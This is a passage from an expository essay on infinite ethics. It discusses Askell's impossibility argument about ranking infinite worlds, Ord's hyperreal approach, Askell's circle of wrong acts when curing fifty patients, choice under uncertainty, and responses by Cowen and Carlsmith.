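The approach also conflicts with Pareto. In a case that *Infinite utility* takes from Askell's thesis, a freezer contains infinitely many embryos, numbered 1, 2, 3, .... They grow up one at a time on an island where lives are worth 1 and 2 in alternate periods. If we thaw the embryos in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, ... instead of 1, 2, 3, ..., person 1 moves from a bad period to a good one and everyone else does as well as before, so the new order is better by Pareto. The paper describes this as peculiar, because the conditions on the island are the same and the order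 of thawing should not matter. But person 1 gets a better life, and a defender of Pareto can point to that gain without giving any importance to the order itself.

### Whether people could trade roles

The four-world argument requires worlds in which people have traded roles completely. Essentialists think some of these worlds are impossible, because a person has certain features necessarily, such as having their actual parents. If Bill Clinton took the role of Abraham Lincoln's father, and Clinton's father took Lincoln's role, Clinton would be his own father's father. Other philosophers, called anti-haecceitists, deny that two possible worlds can differ only in who is who, so they would reject all of Askell's duplicates.

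Askell replies that the duplicates need only be logically possible. Suppose John is the only person in two worlds, happy in one and miserable in the other. The world where he is happy is better. If we learn that he has different parents in the other world, we will still judge it better, even if it is impossible for John to have had different parents. An essentialist could answer that we are imagining somebody very like John, and that a ranking need not cover worlds that could not exist.

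Askell also has a fallback that avoids impossible worlds, the Restricted Permutation Principle, which allows only reassignments that preserve people's essential features. It still covers many pairs of worlds. In Clement and Stormy, the people differ in where they live and how happy they are, and few philosophers would call either of those essential. The restriction matters if one world contains humans and the other hamsters, since many people doubt that a human could have been a hamster.

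The restricted principle does not satisfy anti-haecceitists, because the duplicates still differ from the originals only in who is who. So Askell strengthens Qualitativeness: two pairs of worlds have the same ranking if they match in every ethically relevant respect, which excludes details such as whether a particular blade of grass is wilting. Suppose one world contains only red-haired men and another only blonde women. When the men and women trade places and welfare levels, everyone can keep their own hair color and sex. The duplicates then differ from the originals in more than who is who, so anti-haecceitists can accept them.

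The remaining exceptions are features that are both essential and ethically relevant. For example, if it is good to honour your ancestors, people who necessarily have no ancestors can't take over the roles of people who honour theirs. Askell expects such cases to be far less common. If so, giving up the original Permutation Principle would reduce the number of incomparable worlds but would probably not let us rank Clement above Stormy.

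### Copies of worlds and copies of pairs

If we gave up Qualitativeness, we could rank all worlds by how happy Obama is. Nobody would defend that rule, and Askell doubts that anyone can find a ranking based on people's identities that isn't arbitrary.

Hamkins and Montero, who reject Pareto for infinite worlds, want a stronger principle than Qualitativeness. Under their Isomorphism Principle, a world is exactly as good as any copy with the same structure and the same welfare in each place, whoever lives there. They support it with a story about Dan and Daniela, whose lives have no beginning and no end. Each day is one unit better than the day before, and Dan is always one day ahead. Dan is better off on every date, but the two lives contain the same sequence of days, so Hamkins and Montero think we should be indifferent between them. Askell replies that the story counts only against a Pareto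 principle for times. Her Pareto principle compares whole lives, and neither life has a higher total. *Infinite Utilitarianism* also defends a weak Pareto principle against Hamkins and Montero and argues against their Isomorphism Principle.

A copy of Balmy shows how the Isomorphism Principle differs from Qualitativeness. In the copy, the X and Y people fill all the happy places and the Z people fill all the miserable ones. By the Isomorphism Principle the copy is as good as Balmy, but by Pareto it is better, because the Y people are now happy. Qualitativeness doesn't conflict with Pareto here, because Balmy paired with the copy is not a duplicate of Balmy paired with itself. The Y people's welfare level differs between the two worlds only in the first pair.

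Askell cites an example from Caspar Hare that makes the Isomorphism Principle harder to accept. In it, everyone in a world has a neighbour who is better off. Each person gradually becomes more like that neighbour, until they are exactly as the neighbour was at the start. The world now looks just as it did before, so by the Isomorphism Principle it is no better, even though every person has gained.

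### Rankings that depend on order

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes a way to give infinite sums precise values. He treats the sequence of a sum's running totals as a single number, called a hyperreal. If every period is worth 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, ..., and he calls this infinite number ω. If every period is worth 2, the sum is 2ω. If the first period is worth 0 and all the others 1, it is ω − 1. A gain in any single period therefore raises the value, and swapping finitely many periods doesn't change it.

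Rearranging infinitely many terms can change a stream's value. The stream (1,0,1,0,...) is worth about ω/2, but if we space out the same 1s so that they come every third period, the value falls to about ω/3. Ord accepts this in order to keep Pareto. When the running totals of two streams keep overtaking each other, which sum is larger depends on a technical choice that nobody can specify completely. If we rank two streams only when every such choice gives the same answer, one is better exactly when its running total is higher from some point on.

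But the Pareto principle this method satisfies is about positions in a stream, not people. Suppose one person is born in each period and their lives are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. If everyone is born one period later, leaving an empty first period worth 0, the total falls by ω. Yet each person is exactly as well off as before, so by Pareto for people the two worlds are equally good.

Ord says he can't see how to apply the method to a set of people without positions, so he applies it to welfare spread through space. There it gives the intuitive result for worlds like Clement and Stormy. But it also ranks Balmy above Blustery, and the adding has to start from a privileged point in space, which our universe probably doesn't have.

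Any ranking that depends on order in space or time has the same conflict with Pareto. If we move the people in a world around but keep each person's welfare the same, Pareto implies that the new world and the old one are equally good. Transitivity then implies that the two worlds compare in the same way with every other world. So if people could have lived elsewhere, the ranking can't depend on how welfare is arranged in space or time.

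We could instead put the people themselves on a numbered list and add up their welfare in that order. This is compatible with Pareto, since people keep their numbers wherever they live, but it conflicts with Qualitativeness. If the list repeats the pattern red, red, blue, a world where only the red people are happy ranks above one where only the blue people are happy. Goodman and Lederman's swap of red and blue people rules this out.

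## What incomparability means for moral choice

Suppose we keep all four premises and accept that most infinite worlds are incomparable. That conclusion is about which worlds are better, and we still need to work out what we may do. In the last part of her thesis, Askell asks whether someone who accepts this conclusion can still say that some acts are wrong.

### Curing fifty people

Her example is a choice between curing fifty sick people and leaving them sick. Each of them will have a life at level 1 if you cure them and at level 0 if you don't. Your choice also affects who will be born, because some of the fifty will have different children if they recover, and eventually the whole future population will be different. In an interview, *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Askell explained that this happens easily because anyone who has living descendants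 far enough in the future will by then be an ancestor of everyone alive.

| Act | The fifty | People born only if you cure | People born only if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | infinitely many at 1 and at 0 | – |
| Leave sick | 0 | – | infinitely many at 1 and at 0 |

The Weak People Criterion doesn't rank curing the fifty patients against not curing them, because infinitely many happy people exist only if you cure them and infinitely many others exist only if you don't. The benefit to the fifty doesn't change this, so the two outcomes are incomparable.

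A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, might say that an act is wrong only if an available alternative has a better outcome by this criterion. In finite worlds, this is the ordinary utilitarian rule. Here it permits you to leave the fifty sick. It rules out a third option, in which you cure them in a way that lowers fifty of their happy descendants from 1 to 0, because that outcome contains the same people as the ordinary cure and is worse. We could instead treat every act as wrong unless its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's, but then both curing the fifty and leaving them sick would be wrong.

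None of this arises if our acts have only finite effects. Only finitely many people would then gain or lose from our choice, so the criterion would rank all our options. Askell cites Arntzenius's view that our influence is infinite in Newtonian worlds and in relativistic worlds with an infinite future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2022 essay *On infinite ethics*, thinks current science suggests that our influence is finite, since the speed of light and the growth of entropy limit what we can affect.

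### A circle of wrong acts

Theories that don't judge acts only by their outcomes seem to have an easy answer. Kant thought we have a duty to help others when we can, and a generous person in Aristotle's sense would surely cure the fifty. Askell argues that these theories face the same problem. (If you doubt that they require the cure, you can replace "leave them sick" with "torture fifty happy people for no reason". The welfare levels can be exactly the same.)

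Askell's argument needs only a weak link between acts and outcomes, which she calls Infinite Act Pareto. Suppose the same people exist whichever of two acts you choose, infinitely many of them are worse off by at least some finite amount if you choose the second, and nobody is better off. Then the second act is wrong, and if these are your only options, the first is permissible. She also assumes that for any reassignment of people to roles, there is a duplicate pair of acts that shares every morally relevant feature of the original pair, including intentions and violations of rights. Duplicate pairs, she assumes, have the same moral status.

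Suppose that when your only options are to cure the fifty or leave them sick, curing them is permissible and leaving them is wrong, for whatever reason. Call these acts Cure 1 and Leave 1. We can build a duplicate pair, Cure 2 and Leave 2, in which Cure 2 has the same people as Leave 1. In Cure 2, fifty people who are happy in Leave 1 take the roles of the cured patients. The original patients, who are at 0 in Leave 1, take miserable roles, as do infinitely many of the other people who are happy in Leave 1. Everyone else keeps their level. Infinitely many people are therefore worse off in Cure 2 than in Leave 1, and nobody is better off.

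A third pair completes the circle. Cure 3 has the people of Leave 2, and Leave 3 has the people of Cure 1.

| If you can choose only between | Permissible | Wrong | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure 1 and Leave 1 | Cure 1 | Leave 1 | assumption |
| Leave 1 and Cure 2 | Leave 1 | Cure 2 | Infinite Act Pareto |
| Cure 2 and Leave 2 | Cure 2 | Leave 2 | duplicate of the first pair |
| Leave 2 and Cure 3 | Leave 2 | Cure 3 | Infinite Act Pareto |
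| Cure 3 and Leave 3 | Cure 3 | Leave 3 | duplicate of the first pair |
| Leave 3 and Cure 1 | Leave 3 | Cure 1 | Infinite Act Pareto |

Two pairs would not be enough, because the patients exist in both original outcomes. They would have to keep their own roles, and would then be better off in Cure 2 than in Leave 1.

If you could choose among all six acts at once, every one of them would be wrong, as long as adding options never makes a wrong act permissible. Few people will ever face such a choice, so Askell gives a second version that uses a kind of transitivity. Suppose A is permissible and B is wrong when they are the only options, and B is permissible and C is wrong when those are the only options. Then A is permissible when the only options are A and C. As she words it, this principle is too weak for her argument, because it allows a circle of six as long as any two acts that aren't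 next to each other are both permissible when paired. She also needs C to be wrong when the only alternative is A. With that natural addition, the circle is impossible, so curing the fifty can't be permissible while leaving them sick is wrong. The reverse can't be true either, so the two acts are both permissible or both wrong.

We could avoid this conclusion by rejecting Infinite Act Pareto. Kant, who thought you must not lie even to a murderer at the door, might say that some acts are wrong however many people would benefit. Askell thinks most people would find this hard to accept. If you had to kill one person to stop a villain from torturing and then killing everyone on Earth, including that person, it would seem immoral to refuse, even though the harm you would prevent is only finite.

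We could also reject transitivity. Justin Snedegar has argued that the strength of a reason can depend on what the alternative is. This fits duties to help rather well. Leaving the fifty sick is wrong because you could have cured them. But when the alternative is Cure 2, they are at 0 either way, so that reason doesn't apply. Anyone who rejects transitivity still has to say what you should do if all six acts are available.

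### Choosing under uncertainty

Even if you think the world is probably finite, what you ought to do given limited information can differ from what you ought to do if you knew everything. In a well-known puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. If you secure the shaft they are in, they all live. If you secure the other, they all die. If you partly secure both, one miner dies. You would never partly secure both if you knew where the miners were, but since you don't, choosing anything else seems reckless.

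We can extend the Weak People Criterion to uncertainty by adding up the differences in each possible person's expected welfare, but this still leaves many choices undecided. Suppose one act has a 90% chance of raising everyone in an infinite group from welfare 0 to 1, and the alternative has a 10% chance of doing the same for a different infinite group. The first act seems better, but the differences are +0.9 for infinitely many people and −0.1 for infinitely many others, so the criterion doesn't rank the two acts.

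Naive Dominance is a more promising principle. It holds that an act is wrong if an alternative has an outcome that is better in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none. If these are the only two options, the alternative is permissible. Suppose you are 90% confident that the world is finite and that your choice affects only the fifty. If you are right, curing them is better. If the world is infinite, the outcomes are incomparable, so curing them is not worse. Naive Dominance therefore requires you to cure them.

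Askell shows that it conflicts with another principle, No Infinite Risks. This applies when there is some chance that infinitely many people will be worse off by some finite amount if you choose B rather than A, and no chance that infinitely many will be worse off if you choose A rather than B. In that case, B is wrong, and A is permissible if there are no other options. Consider three acts, where P, Q and R are infinite groups of people:

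| Act | The fifty (finite world, 90%) | P (infinite world, 10%) | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A is better than B in the finite world and incomparable with it in the infinite one, so Naive Dominance favours A. It favours B over C for the same reason. But Q is better off under C than under A, and no other infinite group is worse off, so No Infinite Risks favours C over A. (In the thesis's table, the fifty are at 0 under both B and C, which must be a slip, since B would then not be better than C in either world.)

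The trouble isn't limited to Naive Dominance. Suppose that curing the fifty is permissible and leaving them sick is wrong, for any reason at all, and add a duplicate pair:

| Act | The fifty (finite world, 90%) | P (infinite world, 10%) | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate Cure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate Leave | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Leave beats Duplicate Cure by No Infinite Risks, because Q is better off. Duplicate Cure beats Duplicate Leave, because the two duplicate the first pair, in which Cure beats Leave. Duplicate Leave then beats Cure by No Infinite Risks, again because Q is better off, and this completes the cycle. Only two pairs are needed this time, since No Infinite Risks does not depend on what happens to the fifty.

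Lowering the 10% to one in a billion would change nothing, because No Infinite Risks depends only on whether the probability is zero. Askell argues that it would be irrational to give an infinite world a probability of exactly zero when our best physics allows for one. So you can be almost certain that the world is finite and still have no principle for saying that it is wrong to leave the fifty sick.

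No Infinite Risks is the easiest of these principles to doubt. It requires accepting any finite harm, however certain, for any chance of helping infinitely many people, as long as you don't risk harming infinitely many. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism. Askell defends the principle by pointing out that you should steal the key to a gun cabinet if that is the only way to prevent a mass shooting, and that the case for breaking a rule is even stronger with infinitely many people at stake. This is a good reason to give infinite harms great weight when they are reasonably likely, but it doesn't show that a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting infinitely many people should outweigh any finite harm. Yet if we applied the principle only above some threshold, such as 1%, anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that their acts affect infinitely many people would still face the puzzle.

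### Permitting everything, or ignoring the infinite

If either of two incomparable options is permissible, then you may leave the fifty sick, or torture them, merely because the world might be infinite. Askell calls this "a kind of moral nihilism". The same rule sounds right, though, for Raz's choice between a career in law and one in music.

Carlsmith also argues that incomparability can permit a series of swaps that only loses you money. Take Hamkins and Montero's world with one person at each integer welfare level. In a second world, the same people are each one level higher. A third has entirely different people, again with one at each level. The second world is better than the first by Pareto, so you would pay a dollar to swap the first for the second. The third is incomparable with both, so you may swap the second for the third, and then the third for the first, which leaves you where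 you started, minus a dollar. You could refuse the last swap because you remember having had something better. Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying, because you would be treating the third world as better or worse than one of the others when you don't believe that it is. Still, any view that allows incomparable options, including Raz's, has to deal with such swaps, and the permission to torture is the more serious problem.

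The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed incomparability in an October 2018 blog post responding to the thesis. He argued that if infinite worlds give us no way to choose between our options, we can choose on the basis of the finite possibilities. This works if our options are incomparable in every infinite world. But in the example with A, B and C, the outcomes of A and C are comparable in the infinite world, where C is better for infinitely many people. If we count the infinite world only when the options' outcomes there are comparable, our rankings form the same cycle as before.

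Ignoring infinite worlds altogether would avoid the circle, but Askell objected in her interview with Wiblin and Harris that it could lead us to choose badly. Suppose you can give Bob a small benefit, but leaving him alone would rescue infinitely many people from hell if the world is infinite. If you ignored infinite worlds, you would help Bob. She also objected to ignoring only the outcomes that are incomparable with some other available outcome, because that might leave nothing to consider.

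Cowen also wondered whether small everyday benefits still matter in an infinite universe. If you give him chocolate ice cream, he seems better off, but the universe contains infinitely many ice creams before and after. He suggested that one ice cream might push out another, since the total hasn't grown. This is close to an older worry that Nick Bostrom called infinitarian paralysis in *Infinite Ethics*. If there is already infinite pleasure and pain, a classical utilitarian has to treat ending world hunger and causing a famine as equivalent.

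Pareto resolves this worry. The gift makes Cowen better off and nobody worse off, so the world is better, even though the number of ice creams is still the same infinity. No other ice cream has to disappear. But this assumes the gift has no other effects. If it changes when he goes to bed, and so which children are born and who lives in an infinite future, it raises the same problem as curing the fifty, and Pareto no longer helps.

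### Carlsmith's essay

Carlsmith makes limited use of Askell's work. He mentions her impossibility result along with those of Zame and Lauwers, but says that he hasn't studied any of them closely, and he doesn't discuss the four-world argument. He builds his own case on the conflict between Pareto and a principle much like Strong Anonymity. He does borrow the example of Balmy and Blustery from Askell, and uses it against expansionism.

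He adds his own example, an endless line of utopian planets that never interact. Expansionism implies that moving the planets an inch closer together would justify creating any finite number of hellish worlds, even though nobody on the planets would notice the move. Like Askell, he thinks we should compare lives rather than times. If people lived in a room one after another forever, he would rather give each of them 1,000 slightly less happy years than 100 happy ones, even though whoever was in the room at any given moment would then be less happy.

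Even so, he says expansionism is probably his favourite theory at the moment. He finds Pareto very convincing, but expansionism at least ranks many of the cases that Pareto leaves open. Askell's position is not far from his. She told Wiblin and Harris that she might reject Pareto if her only aim were to avoid incomparability, but that she would very much dislike doing so.

Carlsmith argues that a ranking of worlds would not be enough, because we usually choose between gambles. We can know that heaven is better than Earth and Earth is better than hell without knowing whether to prefer Earth for certain or a coin flip between heaven and hell. To decide, we need to know how much better each world is, or have some other rule for gambles. Arntzenius proposed calculating the expected welfare at each place under each gamble, then comparing the results as if they were ordinary worlds. This requires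 the same places to exist in every possible outcome. Carlsmith sees no natural way to match the places in a two-dimensional world with those in a four-dimensional one, and even a small chance of such a mismatch prevents the comparison.

He thinks we may face such choices even if we can physically affect only finitely many people. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people very like you may be deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a family holiday or on saving a life. If you donate, that is evidence that they will too. If they do, infinitely many people will live who would otherwise have died, and infinitely many families will miss a holiday, so Pareto doesn't rank the two outcomes.

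Carlsmith thinks utilitarians who pride themselves on following a simple theory wherever it leads have the most to lose, because in infinite worlds it is no longer clear what the theory recommends. He considers a version of utilitarianism that maximizes the chance of infinite pleasure without infinite pain, minus the chance of the reverse. Suppose that in one world infinitely many people live in heaven, but each once gets a speck of dust in the eye. In another, infinitely many people live in hell, but each gets a lollipop. Both worlds contain infinite pleasure and infinite pain, so the theory treats them alike. A utilitarian who followed it would therefore swap that heaven for a near-certainty of that hell to gain a minuscule chance of a world containing only one slightly happy, immortal lizard.

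He argues that other theories face the problem too, since even a virtue ethicist has to be able to choose between that heaven and that hell. The problem also affects longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Its defenders often argue that when or where somebody lives makes no moral difference, but expansionism makes the value of a world depend on how people are spread out. This weakens the general claim that location is irrelevant, though it doesn't mean that people far away matter less.

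Carlsmith doesn't recommend any drastic action. He would worry if somebody quit a job preventing pandemics because of an argument about infinity. He would rather help humanity reach a wiser future and leave the problem to people who understand it better. Askell also thought the problem was important but not urgent. She joked to Wiblin and Harris that her thesis "just made things worse", but added that it can help to know exactly which principles we can't hold together.
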